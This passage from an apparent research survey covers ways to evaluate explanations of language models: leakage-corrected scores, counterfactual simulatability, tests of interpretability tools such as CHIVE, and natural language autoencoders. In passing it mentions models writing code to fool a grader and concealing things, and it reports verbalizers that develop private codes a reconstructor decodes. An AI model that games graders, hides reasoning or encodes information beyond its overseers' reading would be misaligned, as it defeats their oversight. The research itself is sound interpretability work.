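On one set of common-sense questions, REV gave vacuous rationales a low score, while LAS and plain simulatability scored them highly. REV was also the only one of the three measures that ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human judges. Chen and colleagues point out that REV can be positive for an explanation of a wrong answer. In one test, GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and LaMDA, an older Google model, 59%, but their reasoning had similar average REV scores (0.92 and 0.99). Both models usually wrote text that supported their answer, whether or not it was correct.

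REV works only if the vacuous rationale leaves some doubt about the answer. It does when the answer is one phrase somewhere in a sentence, because the reader still has to work out which phrase, but not when there are only a few fixed answers. If the vacuous sentence already gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, no explanation can add more than 0.03 bits. This may partly explain why human explanations in e-SNLI had an average REV of only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to the explanations, many of which follow templates such as "A implies B", but their vacuous rationales for that dataset also came from templates that state the answer.

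The third correction, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, trains the reader to ignore the leak:

1. Train a very simple model to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. A simple model can't follow an argument, so these words are probably giveaways.
2. Have a second model rewrite only those words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" then also appears as "The answer is False", but the correct label stays the same in both versions.
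3. Train a reader on all versions, with a penalty if the best way to predict the label differs between them. The giveaway words now point in different directions for the same label, so the reader learns not to use them.
4. Compare this reader, which sees the input and the original explanation, with a reader that sees only the input:

RORA = average of [log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)]

Jiang and colleagues tested all the measures on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale is a list of facts (Norris is a person, and people can ride horses). They compared it with versions that leak the answer:

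| Measure | Facts | Facts, then the answer | Question and answer as one sentence | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, no correction | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA gave similar scores to the facts with and without the answer attached, and scored both above the bare answer. LAS is undefined in two columns because every explanation leaked, which left nothing to average in the non-leaking group. RORA scores depend on the strength of the penalty in step 3. When Jiang and colleagues made the penalty very strong, the reader ignored the facts as well, and all the scores fell towards zero.

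RORA scores also agreed with human judgments about which models wrote the most informative rationales. GPT-4 scored highest (0.283), followed by GPT-3.5 (0.253), Llama 2 7B (0.100) and Flan-T5 (0.061). But the researchers had given these models the answers and asked only for rationales, so GPT-4's high score can't be evidence about how it reaches a decision. REV and RORA measure how well a text supports an answer. Even LAS, which uses the model's own answers, would give the same score to an equally helpful argument by someone who had seen the input and the answer but knew nothing about the model.

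### Predicting answers to changed questions

Leakage arises because the reader predicts the same decision that the explanation discusses. Asking the reader to predict the model's answer to a different question avoids most of it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who believes this explanation should expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation that only restated "yes" would not help the reader predict the answer about penguins. The paper calls this test *counterfactual simulatability*.

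In their version, a language model writes new questions that the explanation seems to bear on, and a reader infers the model's answer to each one, or marks the question as one that the explanation doesn't settle. They compute two scores over the questions that the explanation does settle:

precision = share of these questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

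Both are needed because a narrow explanation can be precise but not very useful. For example, "Muslims do not consume pork" applies to fewer questions than "Humans do not consume meat".

GPT-4 once explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it said no. The explanation was factually sound but misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a related question. Across yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more precise.

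To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced models to argue for the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that the test can detect explanations for an answer the model didn't choose, but not that it can distinguish the model's actual reasons from other good arguments for the answer it did choose.

The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A reader who knows the model's first answer, and how most models answer questions about pork, could do well on related questions without any explanation. Later studies therefore make the reader predict twice. In the two-phase protocol of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader predicts first from the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and then again with the explanation added. The score is the improvement from the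 first prediction to the second.

### Readers who answer the question themselves

Many recent studies use a language model as the reader, because paying people to make thousands of predictions is expensive. But a capable reader may solve the task on its own and make little use of the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found signs of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026).

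The study used text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and names the person's profession. The reader sees 20 example texts with the classifier's predictions and some explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. Some explanations describe concepts found in the classifier's activations, some mark important words, and some are written rationales. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A reader who always picks the correct label should therefore match the classifier's output half the time, for a score of 0.5.

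Readers who saw only a task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score 0.7, a reader has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct prediction. The reader and the classifier probably tend to misclassify the same texts, and some of the supposed mistakes may be errors in the labels. In either case, a score of 0.7 is not evidence that the reader learned anything from an explanation.

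Adding explanations changed few predictions. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and marked it as evidence against "dentist", but both averaged 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. On film reviews, readers gave the correct label almost every time, whatever else was in the prompt. Telling readers to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

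Subtracting the score without explanations stops the reader's own ability from counting in the explanations' favour, but it doesn't show why a difference is small. The explanations may contain nothing useful, or the reader may have ignored something useful because it already had an answer. Poché and colleagues favour the second interpretation because the pattern appeared for three kinds of explanation and three of the four readers, but they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the first.

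One way to stop readers from solving the task is to hide the class names. The classifier's outputs become "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so the reader has to learn what each class means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this brings back leakage in another form. They invented a baseline whose only concepts are the class names. It associates Class_0 with "surgeon", for example, which reveals what the label stands for without explaining how the classifier works. This baseline beat every other concept method.

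Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because "operating theatre" reveals the class nearly as well as "surgeon". Poché and colleagues recommend including the baseline in any test with hidden labels, to show how much of a score comes from decoding the labels. They also recommend using harder or unfamiliar tasks, more of the classifier's errors, and several different readers. Their own readers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger readers might make better use of explanations.

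### Testing explanations of unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a larger test with much stronger readers in August 2026. Instead of classification tasks, they used odd things that models do in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, finds such behaviour and tests its causes by editing prompts:

1. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
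2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a given response shows the behaviour.
3. An agent proposes causes and tests them. For each test, it edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's conclusion.

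In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. This means randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" more than on the arithmetic. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did reduced the error rate only to 73%.

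The agent also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues don't assume these are correct, and their test uses only the measured effects of the edits. A reader sees the conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. To keep the answers clear, they took the true claims from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points and the false claims from edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because each was a hypothesis the agent had chosen to test.

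Some readers could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the model's activations. They could ask an activation oracle questions about part of the conversation, get an NLA's descriptions at up to 32 tokens at a time, or see the most active sparse autoencoder features with their labels. The scores below show how well each reader ranked true claims above false ones (AUC), for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing would score 0.5.

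| What the reader had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Also an NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any reader's predictions, and two of them clearly made Gemini's worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when Karvonen and colleagues allowed more requests or more tokens. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't help.

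To check whether the conversation already contained all the available information, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B with visible reasoning and looked only at claims where the reader of the conversation was unsure. That reader's score fell to 0.78, and the tools still added nothing.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the readers' answers. With the NLA, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its yes-or-no judgement on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Over 80% of these changes were to "no effect", so accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. A reader who expects the tool to reveal a cause may conclude that there isn't one when the tool doesn't show it.

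The NLA usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge model found explicit statements that one caused the other for 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These hints alone gave a score of 0.60, and adding them to the predictions from the conversation raised the score of those predictions by only 0.001, so most of what the NLA revealed was already visible in the text.

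In one failed prediction, a reasonable description misled the reader. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool, and when the agent changed the default, the behaviour disappeared. The NLA's text at those tokens was about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The reader concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the reader had leaned towards the right answer.

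The NLA did help in other cases. Gemma had explained the code fragment "*&a5" as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, but it was actually a by-product of the program that had reconstructed the code. The reader had to predict whether Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and never mentioned reconstructed code, so the reader correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association.

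The tools' descriptions may still be grounded despite these results, because an NLA can describe an activation accurately and add nothing for a reader who has the conversation. Earlier tests of the same kinds of tool were more favourable, but they mostly used planted secrets, such as words that appear nowhere in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where nothing makes it stand out.

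They also give three reasons why the result doesn't settle the tools' value. The test excludes tools that intervene on the model, because changing the prompt or the activations would amount to running the experiment whose result the reader has to predict. Some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score. Finally, the activations may contain the connection between cause and behaviour even though current tools don't report it.

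A summary of the work, also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), compares the test with how Anthropic uses these tools before releasing a model. Most of the CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, while Anthropic investigates behaviours such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Anthropic also tends to ask what the model believed, for example whether it knew it was concealing something, and often focuses on unusually specific outputs that may contain more information than average.

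The question of what a model believed is connected to the question of what caused its action. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that learning a model considered a forbidden action legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the action otherwise. That condition is a claim about what would have happened under different circumstances, which is the kind of claim CHIVE tests. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence.

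A common defence of these tools is that they generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour, including the planned rhyme about a rabbit. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without the cause and asked for five hypotheses. For every case and model, the NLA's explanation was among the first three hypotheses in at least six of ten attempts. The study covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. Still, it shows that a language model might have guessed an NLA's discovery without the NLA.

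### When a model's own explanation helps

The best results in 2026 came from models explaining their own decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked them to make and explain yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Five other models then predicted each model's decision about a similar person, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar person came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain.

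A reader who is already right 90% of the time can't improve by 20 points, so Mayne and colleagues divided the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An increase in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a normalised gain of 30%, because the explanations corrected 30% of the errors. The 18 models had normalised gains of 11% to 37%, and their accuracy increased by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations of medical and business decisions helped more than explanations of decisions in moral dilemmas, where the average normalised gain was 6%.

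For 6% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

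A gain could also come from any sensible argument about heart disease, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. These are the normalised gains for the three best models in each family:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
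| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

This comparison is the most informative in the study because it estimates how much an explanation gains from coming from the model that made the decision. The advantage is consistent but small. In every model family, another model's explanation provided about 90% of the benefit. Most of the benefit is therefore evidence that the explanations are useful, and only the small remainder is evidence that they depend on the model they describe.

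Mayne and colleagues attribute those points to privileged self-knowledge. Part of the advantage could come from the model's access to its own reasoning, although Gemma 3, which doesn't reason before answering, also had the advantage. It could also come from beliefs that shape both the decision and the explanation. A model that has learned to treat age as the main risk for heart disease will use age when it decides and mention age when it explains, even if it never inspects how it made the decision. Its explanation would then predict its decisions better than another model's explanation would.

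Other studies also find that self-explanations can help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and language models as readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. According to Poché and colleagues, Hong and Roth also found that the model's written reasoning helps readers much more than a verbal list of the input features that mattered.

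In CHIVE, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behaviour, and the explanations did not help any of five readers predict the models' decisions. After training on CHIVE's investigations, the models wrote explanations that helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

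The two findings are compatible. In the medical and business tasks, the reader needs to know which features from a short list matter to the model, and a sensible explanation usually mentions them. CHIVE selects behaviour that a sensible observer would not expect, so a sensible explanation is more likely to be wrong. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb* and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

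Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour, without writing an explanation. After training, the models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. To test whether the predictions relied on self-knowledge, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on the same claims about Llama. In each case, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models on a narrower task, in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model has to learn its general habits first and would need more data before any self-knowledge could make a difference.

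## Rebuilding an activation from its explanation

A reader can also try to predict the activation itself from the explanation, as the second half of an NLA does with the verbalizer's text. The distance between the predicted and original vectors gives each explanation a score without human judgement. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

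### How the two models train

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make three copies of the model they want to study. One is the target, which they leave unchanged. Another becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the researchers insert the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. The last copy keeps only the layers up to the one under study and becomes the *reconstructor*, which reads the description and outputs a vector. Training has three steps:

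1. The researchers cut texts off at random points. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each one and lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next.
2. In this *warm start*, the verbalizer learns to write Claude's list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.
3. The two models then train together without Claude's lists. The verbalizer writes descriptions and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor comes to the original activation, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

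Claude never receives the activation, so its lists are guesses from the text alone. Without the warm start, the verbalizer writes nonsense at first. In some early runs that skipped the warm start, its output became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

The score is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE. If h is the original activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the mean activation,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

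Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports 0.712 for a public NLA on text it wasn't trained on.

The denominator makes FVE depend on which activations are in the test. Suppose activations from general web text have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15. The FVE is then 0.7. Activations from a set of similar maths problems might have an average squared distance of only 0.1 from their own mean. With the same error, the FVE on those problems would be −0.5, which is worse than guessing their mean every time. An NLA can therefore score well on varied text by distinguishing maths from cookery, even if it misses the differences between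 maths problems.

### What reconstruction can detect

Reconstruction appears to test grounding because the reconstructor receives neither the activation nor the original passage. Anything it gets right about a particular activation, beyond what is true of activations in general, must come from the explanation. If an explainer always writes "This unit responds to text", the reconstructor can't tell one activation from another, so its best guess is the mean.

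But during training, the reconstructor learns how the verbalizer's descriptions correspond to activations, even if the descriptions are wrong. If the verbalizer consistently shuffled the descriptions of 32 units so that each was attached to the wrong unit, the reconstructor would learn that "legal terms" refers to the unit for French cities, and the FVE could still reach 1. In this respect, reconstruction is like the likelihood gap and unlike a simulation score. Šekrst and Geld therefore treat reconstruction as a test of whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can establish what the words mean.

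A false sentence can also remain in an explanation without conveying anything. If the reconstructor ignores it, the error stays the same, so the sentence can lower the verbalizer's reward only by taking up space.

### The developers' checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the explanations and measuring how far the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Cutting an explanation down to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions caused a large drop, but both edits remove information.

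These results are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, such as an unusual word order or choice of synonym, but weaker evidence against codes in which words consistently stand for something else. A French translation of the misplaced description "legal terms" would still be about legal terms, and a reconstructor that had learned the code could still map it to French cities.

The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims about the input text and check each one. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about the text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

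Deleting a single true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a single false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were too noisy to identify the false claims in a particular explanation. The difference between true and false claims may also come partly from subject matter. Claims about themes are true more often, and if themes account for more of the activation, deleting those claims would increase the error more even if their truth had no effect.

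The reconstructor also allows a causal test. In the NLA's text about the unfinished couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They reconstructed one vector from the original text and another from the edited text, then added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. When they added the difference strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time. If "mouse" had been an arbitrary code word, adding the difference should not have made the model write about mice.

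A second experiment makes it less likely that the added vector only promoted the word "mouse", whatever the model had been planning. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and added the resulting vector at one token of the system prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, although the edit did not mention any particular answer.

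### Training an NLA on false explanations

The warm start uses guesses, so in the summer of 2026 a group of researchers tested what happens when the guesses are bad. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with the same code and texts. They used Claude's ordinary lists for one, and for the other they told Claude to work out the important features and then write related statements that were false. For example, about an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

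Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each jointly trained NLA made about 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody knows the truth about the underlying computation.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lists | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

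The two NLAs are almost equally good at reconstruction, but one makes about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. A high FVE is therefore very weak evidence that an NLA's claims are true. Joint training also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. This fits Chen's finding that joint training increases unsupported detail, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no such decline in their larger models. The low absolute numbers may be specific to a small model trained on a fifth of the usual documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA had many more true claims despite a lower FVE (about 0.61), so FVE is no better for comparing NLAs of different models.

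The group suggests two reasons. The first is that a few true words provide most of the information needed to rebuild the activation. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and both NLAs learned to do the same. For a passage about manual resistance exercises that broke off at "exer", both got "exer" right and invented most of the rest.

*Some observations about NLA explanations* supports this with about 40,000 explanations from a public NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Almost all have three parts, which describe the kind of document, a nearby phrase and the final token, in that order. The format probably comes from the warm-start prompt's instruction to Claude to end with the last token and its role. Deleting the last part increased the reconstruction error much more than deleting the other two together. Activations at whole words were also easier to reconstruct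 than those at spaces or punctuation, presumably because a word such as "rhythmic" already narrows down what the model is processing.

Deleting a paragraph exaggerates its importance if the reconstructor has never received a text with a paragraph missing. The group therefore trained another NLA using only the last paragraphs of Claude's lists, and this NLA reached an FVE of 0.67. This result is better evidence than the deletion test because the reconstructor had adapted to the shorter text, but joint training may have moved other information into that paragraph.

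In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation, and its FVE was 0.64. An NLA that received the activations of those 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its explanations typically contained a run of about 11 tokens copied from the text. A few nearby words can therefore predict most of the variance in an activation, so an NLA that reports those words accurately can still score well when it is wrong about nearly everything else.

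The end of the explanation did not matter most in every study. *NLA Thought Anchors* studied activations from a model approaching its final answer and found that the first sentence mattered most for reconstruction. Which part matters most may depend on the NLA and on where the activation comes from.

The group's second explanation is that the false claims are informative. If Claude invents different falsehoods for different texts, the inventions may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. The experiment cannot separate this from the first explanation. Reconstructing the false NLA's text with a reconstructor trained only on ordinary explanations would help separate the two, because it could use the correctly quoted words but would not have learned the pattern in the inventions.

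Joint training did remove references to Carthage in two further experiments. In one, the group ended each of Claude's lists with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence after the warm start, but joint training eliminated it within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. In the other, Claude wove a love of Carthage through its lists, such as by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations within 100 rounds and to 0.6% within 200.

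False claims could still survive joint training despite these results. The sentence about Carthage was the same for every activation, so it used up part of a 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor. Joint training discourages such constant text, but it does not directly discourage false text that varies with the activation.

### Flipping one claim at a time

An average over whole explanations cannot show which claims the reconstruction relies on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measures this by changing one claim to a false or different alternative and leaving everything else as it was. The score r is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect. For an explanation z and a claim c,

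drop(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

Dingeto calls the claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. "Grounded" here means that the reconstructor uses the claim, which is narrower than the usual sense because a claim could depend on the activation without the reconstructor using it.

Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but few of the claims mattered:

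| Smallest drop that counts | Share of claims that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

One language model that Dingeto tried for making the edits made a clean edit only 68% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made the share of claims that passed look about seven times as high. The results above come from a model whose edits were clean 99% of the time.

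Dingeto points out that the 2% figure is a lower bound. In a related check, the activation was known to encode a topic, but the method detected it only 28% of the time. If flipping claims had the same sensitivity, the corrected figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low. Repetition could also make the figure too low. The NLA's text about the couplet mentions a rabbit many times, so changing one mention might barely affect the reconstruction even though the rabbit matters. Flipping every mention together would be a better test of such a claim.

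Dingeto also altered whole explanations. These are the shares of the original score that remained:

| Change to the explanation | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Remove function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Remove content words | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently uses the explanation's meaning, but mostly its general meaning. Linear probes suggest a reason, since they recovered specific facts about the input from a single activation only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the input's general subject. Many details may not be in the activation in a form that a simple probe can use. If so, the verbalizer has to take them from its prior or leave them out.

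Dingeto tried two training methods that rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, but neither solved the problem. Both raised the reward without raising the share of claims that passed the separate test. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### Detecting private codes

Sometimes the reconstruction depends on a false claim. To study this, Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point between the third and fourth blanks, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

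In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation was "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror", followed by a claim that she goes on to paint and finds a shell. The explanation scored 0.94.

| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Drop when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle, not yet in the story | 0.14 |
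| shell | bead, not yet in the story | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. It depends most on "paint", although the activation contains nothing about what Mia does next. The verbalizer seems to be using the choice of activity as a *private code*, wording that conveys something else about the activation and that the reconstructor has learned to decode.

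Dingeto confirmed this by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's output. If false words carry information only by a convention between the original two models, the new reconstructor should not be able to use them. Flipping the code words lowered the score in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the new one. The new reconstructor still relied on true claims, so the difference was not just due to it being worse at reconstruction. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, which did not reward secrecy.

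Evidence from full-sized NLAs is mixed. Denamganaï tried a similar swap when testing whether explanations could identify true accounts of a conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs did as well as the original. For Gemma 3 12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that part of what the explanations convey is private. The small models' template may make codes unusually easy to develop, because each blank has a short list of possible words and the verbalizer must fill every blank, even those it has no information about.

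Dingeto's remedy is to train the target itself with extra linear predictors that keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the template stories, NLAs for these models got the chosen facts right almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, 44% to 46% of the words the verbalizer reported were true, compared with 6% without the extra training. The method protects only facts chosen in advance, and it cannot repair an NLA for a model that has finished training.

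### Comparing real explanations with guesses

A low reconstruction error would be stronger evidence if nobody could achieve it without seeing the activation. *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) tested this on about 900 competition maths problems. The target models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, had to answer immediately without written working, so any reasoning had to happen inside the network. The NLA then described the target's activation at the last token before the answer.

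Some of the descriptions look like reasoning. When Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the NLA's text included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. But someone who knew only the problem could have written the same thing.

Hu and Greenblatt therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements, using a few real descriptions of other problems as examples. They then gave the imitations to the reconstructor. A single imitation was usually worse than the real description, but the best of ten was as good.

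Picking the best of ten guesses requires comparing each reconstruction with the real activation, so the choice conveys up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about that activation. Judged by reconstruction, the NLA's text is therefore no more informative than the problem statement plus a choice among ten guesses. The reconstruction score cannot rule out that the NLA recovers the problem and then invents the reasoning, though it does not prove that this happens. Even recovering as much as Sonnet can infer from the problem is an achievement, because the verbalizer never receives the problem.

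An even simpler baseline was a constant vector, the average direction of the activations across maths problems. For Qwen, this average was closer to the originals than the NLA's reconstructions were. Much of the NLA's error came from a constant offset, and correcting for it brought over three quarters of the reconstructions closer to the originals than the average was. The researchers then varied only the price of a can of soup in one problem. The average direction beat all three NLAs on this test, though Gemma's NLA still clearly responded to the price, while Qwen's seemed not to. An NLA's explanations are poor evidence about the details of a calculation if it cannot reliably reconstruct such small differences.

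The descriptions were also least useful when the model was wrong, which is when a researcher would most want them. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma's NLA mentioned the model's answer 84% of the time when the answer was right and 47% when it was wrong. In 78 attempts, it never clearly singled out a wrong answer. An NLA that recovered the problem and guessed the rest would produce this pattern, since correct reasoning is easier to invent than another model's mistake. An accurate NLA might also produce it if Gemma had not settled on an answer by that layer.

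When asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561. The NLA's description seemed to explain the error, because it referred to Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. Editing the description and adding the resulting vector to the activation changed the answer to the correct one, 6. By the standard of the rabbit experiment, this would confirm the explanation.

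Two controls weaken this evidence. Claude Opus guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Across 65 promising cases, vectors from edited explanations corrected 11 answers, while vectors from a different problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was apparently enough to change some answers, regardless of the edited explanation's content. Steering experiments with NLAs therefore need vectors from unrelated explanations as a control, because a random vector may not disturb the model in the same way.

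### When better reconstruction stops helping

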